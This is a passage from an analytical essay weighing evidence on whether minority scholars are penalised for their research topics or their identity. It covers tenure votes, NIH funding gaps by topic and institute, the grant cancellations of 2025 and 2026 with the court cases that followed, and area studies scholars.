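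The double standard in the title concerns the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Black and Hispanic candidates with a low h-index were judged more harshly than White and Asian candidates with a similar one, especially if they were women. A writer for the James G. Martin Center, a US policy centre, doubted that there was much anti-Black bigotry to find, since academics share a culture that "reviles invidious racial discrimination". That is an impression from one career in the Northeast and doesn't explain the votes, though we can't tell the voters' reasons from the votes alone.

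Masters-Waage and colleagues compared groups of people, so they tested for a person penalty. They attributed the gap in the college committees to distance, because members who don't know the candidate or the research may fall back on stereotypes about race. But the same distance could produce a topic penalty. A chemist on a college committee may not know why a study of Black churches matters, or that its subfield has few journals and low citation counts. Kozlowski and colleagues found that Black and Latino authors were over-represented on topics that draw few citations, and a low h-index may mean something different on those topics. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to code the candidates' topics and check whether White candidates who study race also lose votes in the college committee.

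Stronger causal evidence comes from Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*. They used 1,804 decisions at six universities to compare candidates considered alone with those whose department was considering someone else for the same rank in the same year. Universities mostly fix when a candidate must be considered, so whether a colleague is considered at the same time is largely chance. The 906 joint and 898 separate candidates had spent the same average time in their previous rank (6.06 years) and had similar h-indexes and grants. Departments with joint cases had more voters, as expected of large departments, and the team adjusted for that.

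Black and Hispanic candidates received 9% fewer negative votes in their departments when they were evaluated alongside another candidate than when they came up alone. The researchers calculated that this would make promotion 16.2% more likely. They reasoned that voters who can compare candidates rely more on the record and less on stereotypes. In a survey of nearly 290 professors who had served on promotion committees, only 17% expected joint evaluation to help minority candidates, while 43% expected separate evaluation to help them.

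This seems to contradict the 2024 study, which found no racial gap in departments. Both findings could be true if departments are harsher on minority candidates who come up alone, and an average over all cases hides it. Judging two candidates together changes neither their race nor their topics, so the change in votes suggests that the same record can get different votes depending on whether the candidate is judged alone. The change doesn't show whether voters had been reacting to race or to topic, because a comparison could also make an unfamiliar topic easier to judge.

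### Epistemic exclusion

Settles and colleagues try to explain how reactions to the person and to the topic combine. They use "epistemic exclusion" to mean the devaluing of scholarship because of two kinds of bias. Disciplinary bias concerns the work, as when psychologists rate numerical studies above interviews. Identity-based bias concerns the person, as when reviewers assume that members of some groups are less competent. According to the theory, reviewers rarely state such assumptions openly and instead criticize the work. The theory also covers scholars who study mainstream topics, because reviewers may treat a mainstream paper as marginal if its author is Black.

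The theory therefore includes a topic penalty and a person penalty, and implies that they are hard to tell apart. To support the topic penalty, Settles and colleagues noted that only 5% of articles in leading journals in three areas of psychology between 1974 and 2018 highlighted race. That figure can't show bias in reviewing without a count of how many such articles authors submitted.

Submission records are better evidence because they allow manuscripts to be compared by topic. Settles and colleagues cite King and colleagues (2018), who studied seven years of manuscripts sent to the *Journal of Management*. In the earlier rounds of review, diversity-focused manuscripts were 12 times more likely than others to be rejected rather than accepted, and 15 times more likely to get an offer of revision rather than acceptance. Both figures compare an outcome with early acceptance, which is rare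 at most journals, so they suggest that editors were slow to accept such work, not that they rejected it 12 times as often. Slower acceptance still uses up time that a researcher on a fixed tenure schedule may not have.

An earlier article also titled *Epistemic Exclusion* (Settles, Jones and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 118 tenure-track faculty of colour at one mostly White research university. Participants said that formal rankings of scholarship and measures of its quality worked against them, and that colleagues informally let them know their research counted for less. Reports varied by race, gender, nationality and discipline. Some coped by asserting themselves, and others looked for recognition outside the university.

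Interviews like these can't establish that a penalty exists, let alone what causes it. The researchers interviewed no White faculty, many of whom also think their departments undervalue them. The interviews also can't separate the effect of a researcher's topic from that of their race or ethnicity, because every participant was a person of colour. Of the faculty invited, 35% of the Black, Latino and Native American group and 23% of the Asian group took part, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

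The study is more credible than that suggests. The invitation described a study of "workplace and work-life experiences" without mentioning devalued research, and interviewers didn't ask about it. Participants themselves brought up how others treated their research, often when asked whether they felt valued. The sample also left out people who had already failed to get tenure or moved elsewhere, and they may have had worse experiences.

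The theory's definition of exclusion raises a harder problem. Settles and colleagues accept that some exclusion is justified, because some work is poor or belongs in another discipline. Their theory covers only unwarranted exclusion, where a department's judgment conflicts with the quality of the work and its reputation in the wider field. A scholar's own account can't establish that conflict. That would require the opinions of outside experts in the same subfield, which US universities already collect in external letters for tenure cases. Comparing those letters with the department's vote would directly test the theory.

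Misra, Kane-Lee and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in *I don't believe that I have been wanted*. They interviewed 32 faculty of colour and 30 White faculty, matched by department and rank, in the sciences and social sciences at one public university in the Northeast. The faculty of colour, mostly the women, described colleagues who devalued their research and kept them from resources and positions. Because of the matching, differences between the groups are less likely to come from discipline or career stage. The study did not match interviewees by research topic, so it doesn't isolate a topic penalty.

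One of their cases also complicates the idea that diversity helps at hiring. Emilia, a Latina academic born abroad, expected a tenure-track post because the university had just hired her husband and because of how it talked about diversity. It gave her a post off the tenure track, though Misra and colleagues admitted that her record may have been weaker than she thought. Diego, a Latino colleague in her department, said that his race had never held him back. He changed his view of the institution after serving on a college-wide committee, where he saw departments where he thought a woman or the only person of colour would struggle to win promotion. His account fits the votes in the 2024 study only loosely, because he was worried about departments and the gap in that study was in the college committees.

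### Diversity work

Universities also ask researchers from under-represented groups to do work that has little to do with their research, such as mentoring students from the same group, sitting on committees that want a minority member, and doing outreach. Amado Padilla named this burden "cultural taxation" in 1994. An article in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, a trade magazine, describes such roles as a hindrance to scholarship that other faculty don't value. In medicine the burden is usually called the "minority tax", which *Addressing disparities in academic medicine* defines as extra responsibilities placed on minority faculty in the name of diversity.

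A university can create this burden without anyone meaning harm. At the university that Misra and colleagues studied, about 8% of science faculty came from under-represented groups. If such a university wanted one of them on every five-person committee, 8% of the faculty would fill 20% of the seats, and each would serve, on average, on nearly three times as many committees as each of their colleagues. The same applies to mentoring. *The Diversity Efforts Disparity in Academic Medicine* notes that there are too few minority medical faculty to provide many mentors of the same race, which leaves more students for each of them.

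Misra and colleagues called the result "overinclusion", meaning that the university relies heavily on the labour of faculty of colour without proper compensation. Women of colour described it most often. Participants were describing their own workloads, and people tend to remember their own service better than their colleagues', but the interviews included White participants in the same departments, which makes the difference harder to dismiss as ordinary complaining. Records of committee seats and advisees would show who does more.

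Some of this work is voluntary. Misra and colleagues cite earlier research in which faculty of colour felt responsible for students from their communities and found the work meaningful. As with the choice of topic, it is hard to tell whether someone is acting from a sense of duty or because a dean expects it. Settles and colleagues cite research in which Native American faculty were expected to teach Native American content and to be role models for all Native American students. Such expectations channel people into labour, and they depend more on who the person is than on what they study. A White scholar who studies Native American history may have to teach the course, but is unlikely to be expected to act as a role model.

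Extra committee work hurts a professor's chances of promotion if promotion depends mostly on research. A professor who spends an extra half-day a week on committees loses about 150 working days over six years, assuming 50 working weeks a year, which could be enough time for several articles. Masters-Waage and colleagues controlled for research output in their main comparison, so they could not detect that loss there. The extra negative votes they found are therefore in addition to whatever minority candidates lose by having less time to publish.

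Supportive colleagues disagree about whether to mention this work in a tenure letter. *A guide for writing anti-racist tenure and promotion letters* argues that Black scholars miss out on tenure because universities define excellence narrowly and overlook their mentoring and representation work, and it urges letter writers to take a broader view of how scholars contribute. Spitzmueller told Inside Higher Ed that a supportive letter should instead be about scholarship, because committees may take praise for diversity work as a sign that there is little research to praise.

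The evidence favours Spitzmueller's advice for a candidate who needs votes now. In the 2024 study, the harsher treatment of Black and Hispanic women was less pronounced when external reviewers wrote more about their scholarship. But this is a correlation, and reviewers probably write more about scholarship when there is more to admire, which the h-index captures only partly. The guide is also meant to change what committees value, and a letter that leaves out the mentoring doesn't help with that.

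A university can change its promotion rules instead of relying on letter writers. *Disrupting the Status Quo* describes a campus that revised its promotion and tenure criteria for faculty who make diversity, equity and inclusion work their main focus. Such rules could turn this work from a burden into a route to seniority, but only for people who stay with it. A chemist who mentors every Black student in the department because nobody else will, but would rather do chemistry, gains more when colleagues take on half of the students.

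## Do these topics cost researchers grant money?

In US biomedical science, a professor who wants tenure usually needs a large grant as well as articles. In *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health*, Taffe and Gilpin (2021) call grants "essential career currency" because a grant pays for the staff and students who produce the articles, and the articles help to win the next grant. The most sought-after grant is the R01, which funds projects that scientists design themselves. It comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. If NIH funds some topics less often than others, people who work on them will fall behind before a promotion committee can devalue their work.

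### Race and topic in NIH applications

Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues at NIH analysed 157,549 R01 applications from 2011 to 2015 in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (2019). NIH funded 10.7% of the applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from White scientists. Between 2000 and 2006 the rates were higher, at about 17% and 29%, but their ratio was similar. Applicants report their own race to NIH, so the team didn't have to infer it from surnames, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for authors.

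Hoppe and colleagues sorted the applications by topic using word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar uses, such as "insulin", "glucose" and "diabetes", get similar lists. They combined the lists for the words in each application's title, abstract and aims into one list, then grouped similar applications into 150 clusters. When specialists sorted a sample by hand, their results matched the computer's 97.6% of the time.

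NIH funded 28.7% of the applications in a topic cluster about smell, but 7.5% in one about ovaries and fertility. Of the applications from Black scientists, 37.5% fell into 8 clusters, whose typical words included "socioeconomic", "disparity", "adolescent" and "risk". Six of those 8 had award rates significantly below the average. White scientists also did worse in them, which suggests that the topics themselves lowered the odds of funding.

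The study's abstract says that topic choice accounts for over 20% of the funding gap, but that figure covers only part of the process. Three reviewers first score each application. A panel then discusses roughly the better half and gives each a final score, and one of NIH's institutes decides what to fund. Among discussed applications, White scientists had a 28% chance of an award. Black scientists with similar records had a chance 3.2 percentage points lower, or 2.5 points lower after also controlling for topic. The abstract's claim is based on this 21.1% reduction in the gap. At the earlier step, Black scientists were 8.6 points less likely to have their application discussed, and controlling for topic reduced this only to 8.2. Because the earlier step contributed most to the funding gap, topic probably explains well under 20% of the whole gap.

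Reviewers may have had good reasons to prefer some topics. To check, Hoppe and colleagues compared the papers that came out of the grants. Those from the topics with the lowest award rates typically had more influence, measured by citations relative to their field, than those from the topics with the highest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because where NIH funds a smaller share of projects, only the strongest get through, so the funded ones can be excellent even if the rejected ones were poor.

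### Splitting a gap into two parts

Two groups of researchers can win grants at different rates partly because they apply to study different topics and partly because their success rates differ on the same topics. The example of an invented funder that supports two topics, community health and cell biology, shows how to separate these causes.

| | Community health | Cell biology | Overall success |
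|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: share of its bids | 70% | 30% | |
| Group A: success rate | 8% | 16% | 10.4% |
| Group B: share of its bids | 30% | 70% | |
| Group B: success rate | 10% | 20% | 17.0% |

Group A's overall rate is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 16 = 10.4%, and Group B's is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17%. The gap is 6.6 points.

The simple average of the two groups' success rates is 9% in community health and 18% in cell biology, a difference of 9 points. The share of bids in cell biology is 40 percentage points higher for Group B, so topic mix accounts for 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points of the gap between the groups. The two groups' shares of bids average 50% in each topic. Group B's success rate is 2 points higher in community health and 4 points higher in cell biology, so differences within topics account for 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 points. The two parts add up to 6.6 points.

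Averaging is a compromise between two estimates of how much of the gap the topic mix accounts for, which are 3.2 points with Group A's success rates and 4.0 with Group B's. Group A's rates are the useful ones for a member of Group A who is thinking of changing topic. If the whole group copied Group B's mix and kept its own success rates, it would reach 13.6%, still 3.4 points short of Group B.

The part due to topic mix may reflect interest or channelling, as the last two sections showed. The part within topics may reflect reviewer bias, but also differences in applicants' records or universities. Among the NIH applicants, 47.4% of applications from Black scientists came from people who had never held a major NIH grant, compared with 24.9% for White scientists. The size of each part also depends on how finely one divides the topics. If "community health" includes both cheap surveys and costly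 trials, and the two groups propose them in different proportions, that difference in mix will be counted as a difference within the topic.

Hoppe and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much topic mix matters in the real data. The 8 clusters where Black applicants were most concentrated had award rates between 11.2% and 17.2%, compared with 16.3% for all R01 applications. These clusters received 37.5% of Black applicants' applications. Even if all 8 had been at 11.2%, which is 5.1 points below average, they would have lowered Black applicants' overall rate by about 1.9 points, and the gap was 7 points. The mix could matter somewhat more than that, because Black applicants' remaining applications may also have leaned towards topics with low rates.

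### Reviewers or institutes?

Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred some topics over others, but a later reanalysis led by one of the team, Michael Lauer, reached a different conclusion. NIH assigns applications largely by subject to 24 grant-awarding institutes and centres, each with its own mission and budget. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) examined whether some topics did badly because they went to institutes that fund few applications.

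The analysis covered 96,697 new NIH applications, excluding resubmissions and renewals, which usually do better. Two of the original 150 topics were data errors, and half of the applications from Black applicants fell into 15 of the remaining 148. Panels discussed 47.2% of the applications on those 15 topics and 45.8% of the rest, with median scores of 40 and 39 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90. Reviewers treated the two groups of topics almost alike, but NIH funded 8.2% of applications on the 15 topics and 8.8% of the others.

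The table shows seven of the institutes.

| Institute | First-time applications | From Black applicants | Award rate | Budget in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 2,026 | 0.7% | 15.5% | $0.68bn |
| General medical sciences | 9,781 | 1.2% | 12.9% | $2.37bn |
| Nursing research | 1,180 | 4.7% | 9.1% | $0.14bn |
| Cancer | 15,906 | 1.3% | 6.6% | $4.95bn |
| Child health and human development | 5,454 | 3.1% | 6.2% | $1.29bn |
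| Minority health and health disparities | 829 | 14.8% | 6.2% | $0.27bn |
| Arthritis, muscle and skin diseases | 2,656 | 1.1% | 6.1% | $0.52bn |

When Lauer and colleagues accounted for each institute's award rate, the link between the 15 topics and lower funding almost disappeared. Researchers who study health disparities (differences in health between social groups) still face a topic penalty, because applications on that subject go to an institute with a low award rate. But retraining reviewers won't help if the institute can fund only one in sixteen of its applications.

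The minority health institute's small budget may not fully explain why it funded so few applications, because it also received few. Its 2015 budget came to about $324,000 per application, close to the eye institute's $338,000. This comparison is crude, since the applications cover five years, but it suggests that the minority health institute spent more of its money on things other than first-time R01 grants, such as its programme of research centres at minority-serving universities. Low award rates also aren't limited to identity-related topics, as the figures for cancer and arthritis show.

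The table can't account for most of the racial gap either. If every application had succeeded at its institute's average rate, Black applicants at the 19 institutes that Lauer and colleagues list would have won about 8.4% of the time and everyone else about 8.8%. The coefficients in their model imply actual rates of about 6.1% and 8.7%, so the choice of institute explains roughly 0.4 points of a 2.6-point gap. This is close to their own estimate, in which adjusting for institute award rates shrank the effect of race by 14%. Adjusting for topic alone shrank it by 5%, but their measure of topic was cruder than the earlier study's, because it recorded only whether an application was on one of the 15 topics. NIH staff wrote both papers, so neither is an outside check, although Lauer and colleagues published their data and code.

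### The gap within topics

In Hoppe and colleagues' data, Black applicants did worse than White applicants on topics with high award rates and on topics with low ones. Their full model, which included topic, career stage, past grants, citations and type of university, explained 42% of the funding gap. Taffe and Gilpin objected that the paper's title and NIH's press release emphasized applicants' choice of topic, even though it left about 80% of the gap unexplained.

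They also noted that institutes sometimes use their discretion to fund applications with poor scores. By Taffe's estimate, institutes funded about 119 applications from White scientists that reviewers had ranked between the 35th and 59th percentiles (lower is better), and none from Black scientists. But only about 1.5% of applications came from Black scientists, while in NIH's earlier data about 70% came from White scientists. With equal odds, only two or three funded applications from Black scientists would be expected for every 119 from White scientists, so zero could easily be chance. Their better argument is practical. The 119 awards equal almost half of all the grants that Black applicants won, so a small change in how institutes use their discretion could close much of the gap.

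*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* (Prakash, Lee and Erosheva, 2026), a later study from outside NIH, examined which applications panels chose to discuss. Among applications from 2014 to 2016, panels discussed 56.4% of those from White scientists and 43.9% of those from Black scientists. The researchers estimated how much this gap would shrink if Black applicants had the same distribution of a given characteristic as White applicants. Equalising institutes and review groups, which stand in for the field of science, barely reduced the gap, and neither did equalising career stage, degree and the university's funding. Only equalising reviewers' preliminary scores nearly eliminated it, leaving a difference of 0.1 points.

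That result partly follows from how review works, since panels decide what to discuss mainly by looking at those scores. It doesn't explain why the scores differ. Prakash and colleagues assumed that no unobserved factor affected both the scores and the selection, but acknowledged that unrecorded differences in proposal quality could break this assumption. Their categories are also much broader than 148 topics. Still, the finding fits Lauer and colleagues' work, because an institute's award rate can only matter after reviewers have finished scoring.

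Bias against Black scientists' names may be one cause of the lower scores, but the evidence is mixed. Taffe and Gilpin describe an experiment in which researchers put typically White or Black names on otherwise identical applications and found little racial bias in the initial scores. However, it used only 48 proposals, all of which had already won funding, and some reviewers guessed its purpose. NIH also tested removing applicants' names from 1,200 applications, and the scores of those from Black scientists did not improve. Some reviewers could still identify the applicants, since scientists cite their own work and often study very specialised subjects.

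The gap may also arise because small disadvantages accumulate. Hoppe and colleagues found that the citation record of the papers an applicant listed explained 26.1% of the gap among discussed applications, and the number of earlier applications and awards explained 20.3%. After their first award, new Black investigators narrowed the gap with White investigators in producing highly cited papers. Missing a first grant may therefore weaken an applicant's record and hurt their next application.

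Applying to other funders doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Award rate inequities in biomedical research* (Zimmermann, Klavans and colleagues, 2022) compared proposals from the University of Michigan's medical school between 2010 and 2022. Black researchers won 23% of the R01 and similar grants they applied for, compared with 30% for White researchers. The figures were 19% and 32% for other federal grants, 61% and 73% for industry grants, and 33% and 37% for non-profit grants. The sample included only 50 Black researchers, and four more awards to them would have closed the R01 gap. Hispanic researchers did better than White researchers in three of the four grant categories, so these gaps don't affect all minority groups. Differences in topic could explain some of the gaps, but the study didn't record topics.

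The national gap has since narrowed, though Prakash and colleagues report that it still exists. According to *Black women in HIV research*, a commentary on the obstacles these scientists face, about 175 of 775 Black applicants (23%) won an R01 or equivalent grant in 2021, and just over 250 of about 850 (29%) did in 2022. These are shares of applicants, some of whom applied more than once, so they are not comparable with the award rates above.

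### The advice to add mechanistic work

A common response to these figures is to tell young researchers to broaden their topics. In *Strengthening and Sustaining Inter-Institutional Research Collaborations and Partnerships*, Hedges, Soliman and colleagues (2021) summarised a workshop for research centres at minority-serving universities. They urged the centres not to let others pigeonhole them as doing only health disparities research, and suggested that junior researchers add mechanistic studies, which look at how a disease works in the body. For example, someone who studies why Black patients have more strokes might add a project on how high blood pressure damages arteries.

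Whether a mechanistic focus raises the chance of a grant depends on which institute receives the application. In Hoppe and colleagues' data, mechanistic work was more common among topics with high award rates, but mechanistic topics appeared across the whole range of award rates. An application in basic biology would probably go to the general medical sciences institute, which funded 12.9% of first-time applications. One on how tumours grow would probably go to the cancer institute, which funded 6.6%, only slightly more than the minority health institute.

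The advice to add mechanistic projects asks researchers to adapt to what gets funded. Hoppe and colleagues suggested that institutes adapt instead, by setting aside discretionary money for strong applications on topics that reviewers undervalue. Broadening also takes time and facilities that a junior researcher may not have. Hedges and colleagues reported that senior staff at larger, mostly White universities who mentored junior faculty from Morehouse School of Medicine, a historically Black institution in Atlanta, often steered them into community outreach instead of helping them develop their own research. That would have left the junior faculty less able to follow the advice. Nobody seems to have tested the advice by comparing researchers who added mechanistic projects with similar ones who didn't.

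### The cancellations since 2025

In all these studies, NIH judged applications on disparities one at a time. In February 2025, shortly after President Trump's second term began, an internal NIH directive moved money away from research related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), along with other topics. Agencies had almost always funded grants to their planned end if progress was satisfactory, but now they cancelled grants that were already running.

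In *Characterization of Research Grant Terminations at the National Institutes of Health*, Liu, Kadakia and colleagues (2025) counted 694 NIH grants cancelled between 28 February and 8 April 2025. The grants were worth $1.81 billion, of which $544 million was unspent. The minority health institute lost 77 of its 864 grants, which made up 29.6% of its active funding, the highest share at any institute. Across NIH, one in five of the cancelled grants supported training or early-career researchers. Liu and colleagues could not classify the grants by topic or establish why NIH had ended each one.

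Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,291 cancelled grants and $2.45 billion withdrawn in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*. In *Ginexi Written Testimony*, Ginexi (2026) told a US House of Representatives committee that NIH had ended or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026, with more than $450 million still lost.

Officials at several agencies chose which grants to cancel by searching for words such as "diversity". Jefferson Public Radio's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation cancelled projects on the diversity of leaves and soil bacteria. NIH also cancelled a $36 million dementia grant at the University of California, Davis, because it focused on diversity, a focus the first Trump administration had required of applicants. NIH restored the grant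 shortly after a news story appeared.

Researchers and states sued, with mixed results. In June 2025, federal judge William Young in Massachusetts ruled the NIH directive illegal and ordered NIH to restore hundreds of grants. In August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let $783 million of the cuts proceed during the litigation but left in place the block on applying the anti-DEI guidance to future funding, according to TRT World's *Supreme Court lets Trump slash $783M in research funding in anti-DEI push*. Researchers who wanted their money back would have to claim it in a different court.

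NIH settled with 16 states in December 2025 over grant applications it had delayed or refused. It agreed to review them in the usual way, without applying the directive, and issued 528 decisions on the day of the settlement. But the agreement left out nearly 850 cancelled grants, according to Higher Ed Dive's *What's in NIH's settlement over delayed research funding?*

Researchers at the University of California argued that grant cancellations punished them for their views and so violated the First Amendment. A federal district court and then an appeals court agreed that this was likely, and on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. Federal agencies had cancelled more than $900 million of the university's grants in the first seven months of 2025, and courts had already made them restore almost all of it. About $59 million in grants from the National Science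 Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities was still at issue, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The refusal doesn't bind courts in other parts of the country, though the researchers' lawyers expect it to persuade them.

### When the next grant comes from the same place

These rulings mostly protect grants that scientists already hold. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can’t revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules* reports that in July 2026 another federal judge ruled that agencies can't cancel existing grants just because their priorities have changed. The states that brought the case had not challenged past cancellations. The appeals court in the California case distinguished rejecting applicants for their views from not funding a programme at all. An administration that never opens a programme on health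 disparities is therefore on safer legal ground than one that cancels existing grants.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has said much the same about renewals. According to Black Enterprise's *NIH Agrees To Resume Grants Considerations Stalled By Trump Orders*, he accepted that NIH can't cut the grants that courts ordered it to restore, but said that at renewal "those grants no longer meet NIH priorities". A researcher who wins in court may keep a laboratory open for two more years and then have nowhere to apply for funding. Ginexi also described a proposed government-wide rule that would let political appointees end NIH grants at any time without cause.

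When NIH cancelled grants because they concerned equity, the losses fell heavily on scientists from the groups being studied. A team at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to 1,918 researchers whose grants NIH had cancelled for various reasons, and 941 replied. *Targeted termination of scientific grants and minoritised researcher status* (2026) found that 48.6% of the respondents who lost a grant because it concerned equity were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. These researchers were nearly three times as likely as White men in the survey to have lost a grant for this reason, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*. Everyone surveyed had lost a grant, so the results can't show how likely minority scientists in general were to lose one, and those with the strongest feelings may have been more likely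 to reply. The results do show how penalising a topic can hurt one group more heavily without anyone looking at applicants' race.

The risk that an administration turns against a topic also differs in kind from a low award rate. In Lauer and colleagues' data, working on one of the 15 topics lowered an applicant's chance of an award by about half a percentage point. An applicant could make up for that by applying more often, because one rejection doesn't cause the next. When an administration turns against a topic, everyone who works on it loses money at the same time. Suppose a laboratory has two grants, and in any year each funder has a 10% chance of dropping the topic. If the funders decide independently, the chance of losing both grants is 1%. If both grants come from the same agency, it is close to 10%.

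Few funders can replace NIH for large studies of health disparities. A team studying HIV and drug use won a five-year, $3.8 million NIH grant in August 2024 and lost it seven months later. In *Understanding social context in HIV and drug use via community-informed computational modeling*, the team wrote that neither industry nor non-profit foundations offer grants of that size for a single observational study of health disparities. In August 2025 a court ordered NIH to restore the money, but when the team wrote the paper, it had heard nothing from NIH and was considering studying fewer cities and interviewing fewer people.

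Working on a mainstream subject did not fully protect researchers. Of the more than 2,000 grants that NIH ended by May 2025, about 600 were ended regardless of topic because they belonged to universities that the administration was punishing as a whole, supposedly over antisemitism. Columbia University alone had lost 157 by early April. But a Columbia scientist who studied cartilage could still take the project to another university, while one who studied health disparities would have had the same problem there. Rebecca Fielding-Miller, who led the San Diego survey, worried that researchers who can't or won't change topic would lose their place in the field.

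## What became of scholars who studied their own region in area studies?

Scholars of foreign languages and regions also lost federal grants in September 2025, when the US Department of Education cancelled every grant in its main programme for area studies, the university fields organised around a world region and its languages. The programme dates from 1958 and the first centres are older, so area studies is a long-running example of a regional niche. Some people who had grown up abroad got their first academic post in the United States through area studies, and a few became leading figures in their disciplines. But several disciplines came to value research on a single foreign country less than general theory, while research on the United States was often treated as general.

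### Cold War money

Private foundations paid for the first centres. The Rockefeller Foundation helped Columbia University open a Russian Institute in 1946, and the Carnegie Corporation did the same for Harvard's Russian Research Center in 1948. The Ford Foundation then spent far more, giving 34 universities about $270 million for area and language studies between 1953 and 1966, according to the historian Bruce Cumings.

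Anderson (2003), in *The Global Reach of American Social Science*, describes how economists, sociologists and political scientists had built their disciplines by studying their own societies and had left other places to anthropologists. When the United States took on a larger role in the world, area studies let them study foreign countries without giving up the claim that their disciplines were universal sciences. But they were never comfortable with the field, and historians, anthropologists and scholars of literature and the arts were overrepresented in it.

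Less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which offered low-cost loans to students of science, mathematics and foreign languages, according to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). Title VI of the act paid for area studies. *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* (Magdó, 2026) describes its two main schemes, one that supports university centres and one that pays students to learn languages that few Americans study. To win the grants, universities had to invest in language teaching and in professors who knew the region.

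That created work for people who already spoke the languages. But only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can get the fellowships, so a Hungarian refugee who had settled in Ohio could get one, while a Hungarian on a student visa had to rely on a foundation, the university or a teaching job.

Several émigrés who studied their own region had very successful careers. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economist from Odessa, worked on the Soviet economy for the US Federal Reserve before Harvard hired him in 1948. Richard Pipes, who had left Poland as a teenager, kept working on the region as he became senior, directing Harvard's Russian centre and later advising President Reagan on the Soviet Union. Zbigniew Brzezinski, also Polish-born, began with research on Soviet politics and later became President Carter's national security adviser, a job that covered the whole world.

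These are the careers people remember, and they concern the country that most worried the US government. Other émigrés took part without becoming scholars. In the early 1950s, Harvard researchers funded by the US Air Force interviewed hundreds of Soviet refugees. Harvard's social scientists used the refugees' knowledge in their books, much as a data set can use an annotator's knowledge of Albanian without the annotator becoming a co-author.

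The regional niche also became less important as a way into US universities. According to Anderson, Americans earned about two-thirds of US economics doctorates in 1977 but fewer than half by 1989. In 2000, some distinguished economics departments had no Americans among their first-year students. The foreign students in these departments had entered through a discipline, and the dissertations that Singhal and Sierminska classified suggest that many went on to fields with no tie to a region, such as macroeconomics.

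### Area specialists and general theory

Over the same decades, the standards for judging scholars within the disciplines changed. Anderson dates the shift to the 1960s, when revolts against US policy at home and abroad made it hard for social scientists to claim both scientific standing and influence over policy. They turned towards their own professional communities, where they expected colleagues to judge them on their skills in econometrics, formal modelling and game theory. Anderson adds that an American student could once earn a doctorate merely for being the first to do fieldwork in a particular place, but that this era ended.

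The dispute over area studies became public in the 1990s. In 1996 Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist, was president of the American Political Science Association's comparative politics section. He warned in its newsletter that many political scientists thought area studies had failed to produce scientific knowledge and saw area specialists as having left the social sciences for the humanities. The following year, in *Area Studies and the Discipline*, he argued for combining area studies with political science. In his view, specialists know which facts about a place need explaining, and building a formal model makes them state exactly what they think causes what.

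Bates had done this himself. After years of studying African politics, he asked in *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981) why governments in mostly rural countries paid farmers so little. His explanation, which was not specific to Africa, was that governments kept food cheap to placate city dwellers, who could bring them down. Farmers were numerous but scattered, and governments could buy the support of the more powerful ones with subsidised fertiliser or loans.

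Bates's critics doubted that the exchange would be equal. Chalmers Johnson, a specialist on Japan, and E. B. Keehn had already attacked rational choice theory in *A Disaster in the Making* (1994). The theory explains politics by assuming that people consistently pursue their own interests. Johnson and Keehn argued that its users were fitting American assumptions onto Japan, often without the language skills to check them. Funders were also changing their approach, and in 1996 the Social Science Research Council closed the committees for each world region that it had run with the American Council of Learned Societies.

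For a young scholar, the dispute mattered because area centres rarely appoint professors on their own. Someone who studies Indonesian elections usually needs a political science department to hire them and, about six years later, to give them tenure. Learning Indonesian and doing fieldwork may take two or three years, during which another candidate can learn statistics and publish from existing data. If the department then judges candidates by their articles in general journals, the Indonesia specialist is at a disadvantage. Regional expertise is less of a handicap in history departments, because nearly all historians specialise in a place and a period.

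That describes a mechanism, and the dispute produced much more argument than data on jobs. A good start on a fair test would be to take the dissertation abstracts that Kim and colleagues searched for references to women and search them for country names, using a similar word list. The test should also count jobs outside universities, because Title VI was meant to produce expertise for many kinds of employer. A Persian speaker who went to work for the State Department would be one of its successes.

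### Why Japan is a case and the United States is not

Journal articles offer more direct evidence of how social scientists treat regional work. *Keep It Abstract, Keep It Equal* (Igarashi, 2025) examined 289 articles from 2021 to 2025 in two leading general journals, the *American Sociological Review* and the *American Journal of Sociology*. The sample left out papers with no particular location, such as pure theory. A graduate student coded whether each article gave any reason for studying its location and whether it warned that the findings might not hold in other countries.

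| Place studied | Share of articles | Gave a reason for the choice | Named the place as a limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America (all but one on the US) | 70% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Western Europe | about 10% | 53% | 67.9% |
| Other countries | 13% | 60% | 50% |

Most of the remaining articles compared countries. The figure of 0.5% amounts to one article in about 200.

The clear gap in the table is between the United States and everywhere else, in two journals based in the United States. Igarashi instead describes a divide between a core, made up of North America and Western Europe, and a periphery, and the abstract says that sociologists rarely face these demands when they study Western Europe. The table doesn't support that, because more than half of the articles on Western Europe justified their choice of country, and they were more likely than articles on the rest of the world to name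 it as a limitation. With only about 28 articles on Western Europe and 38 on other countries, the differences between those two groups could easily be chance. Igarashi suspects that a leading European journal would treat Europe differently, but argues that being national is no excuse for journals with this much prestige.

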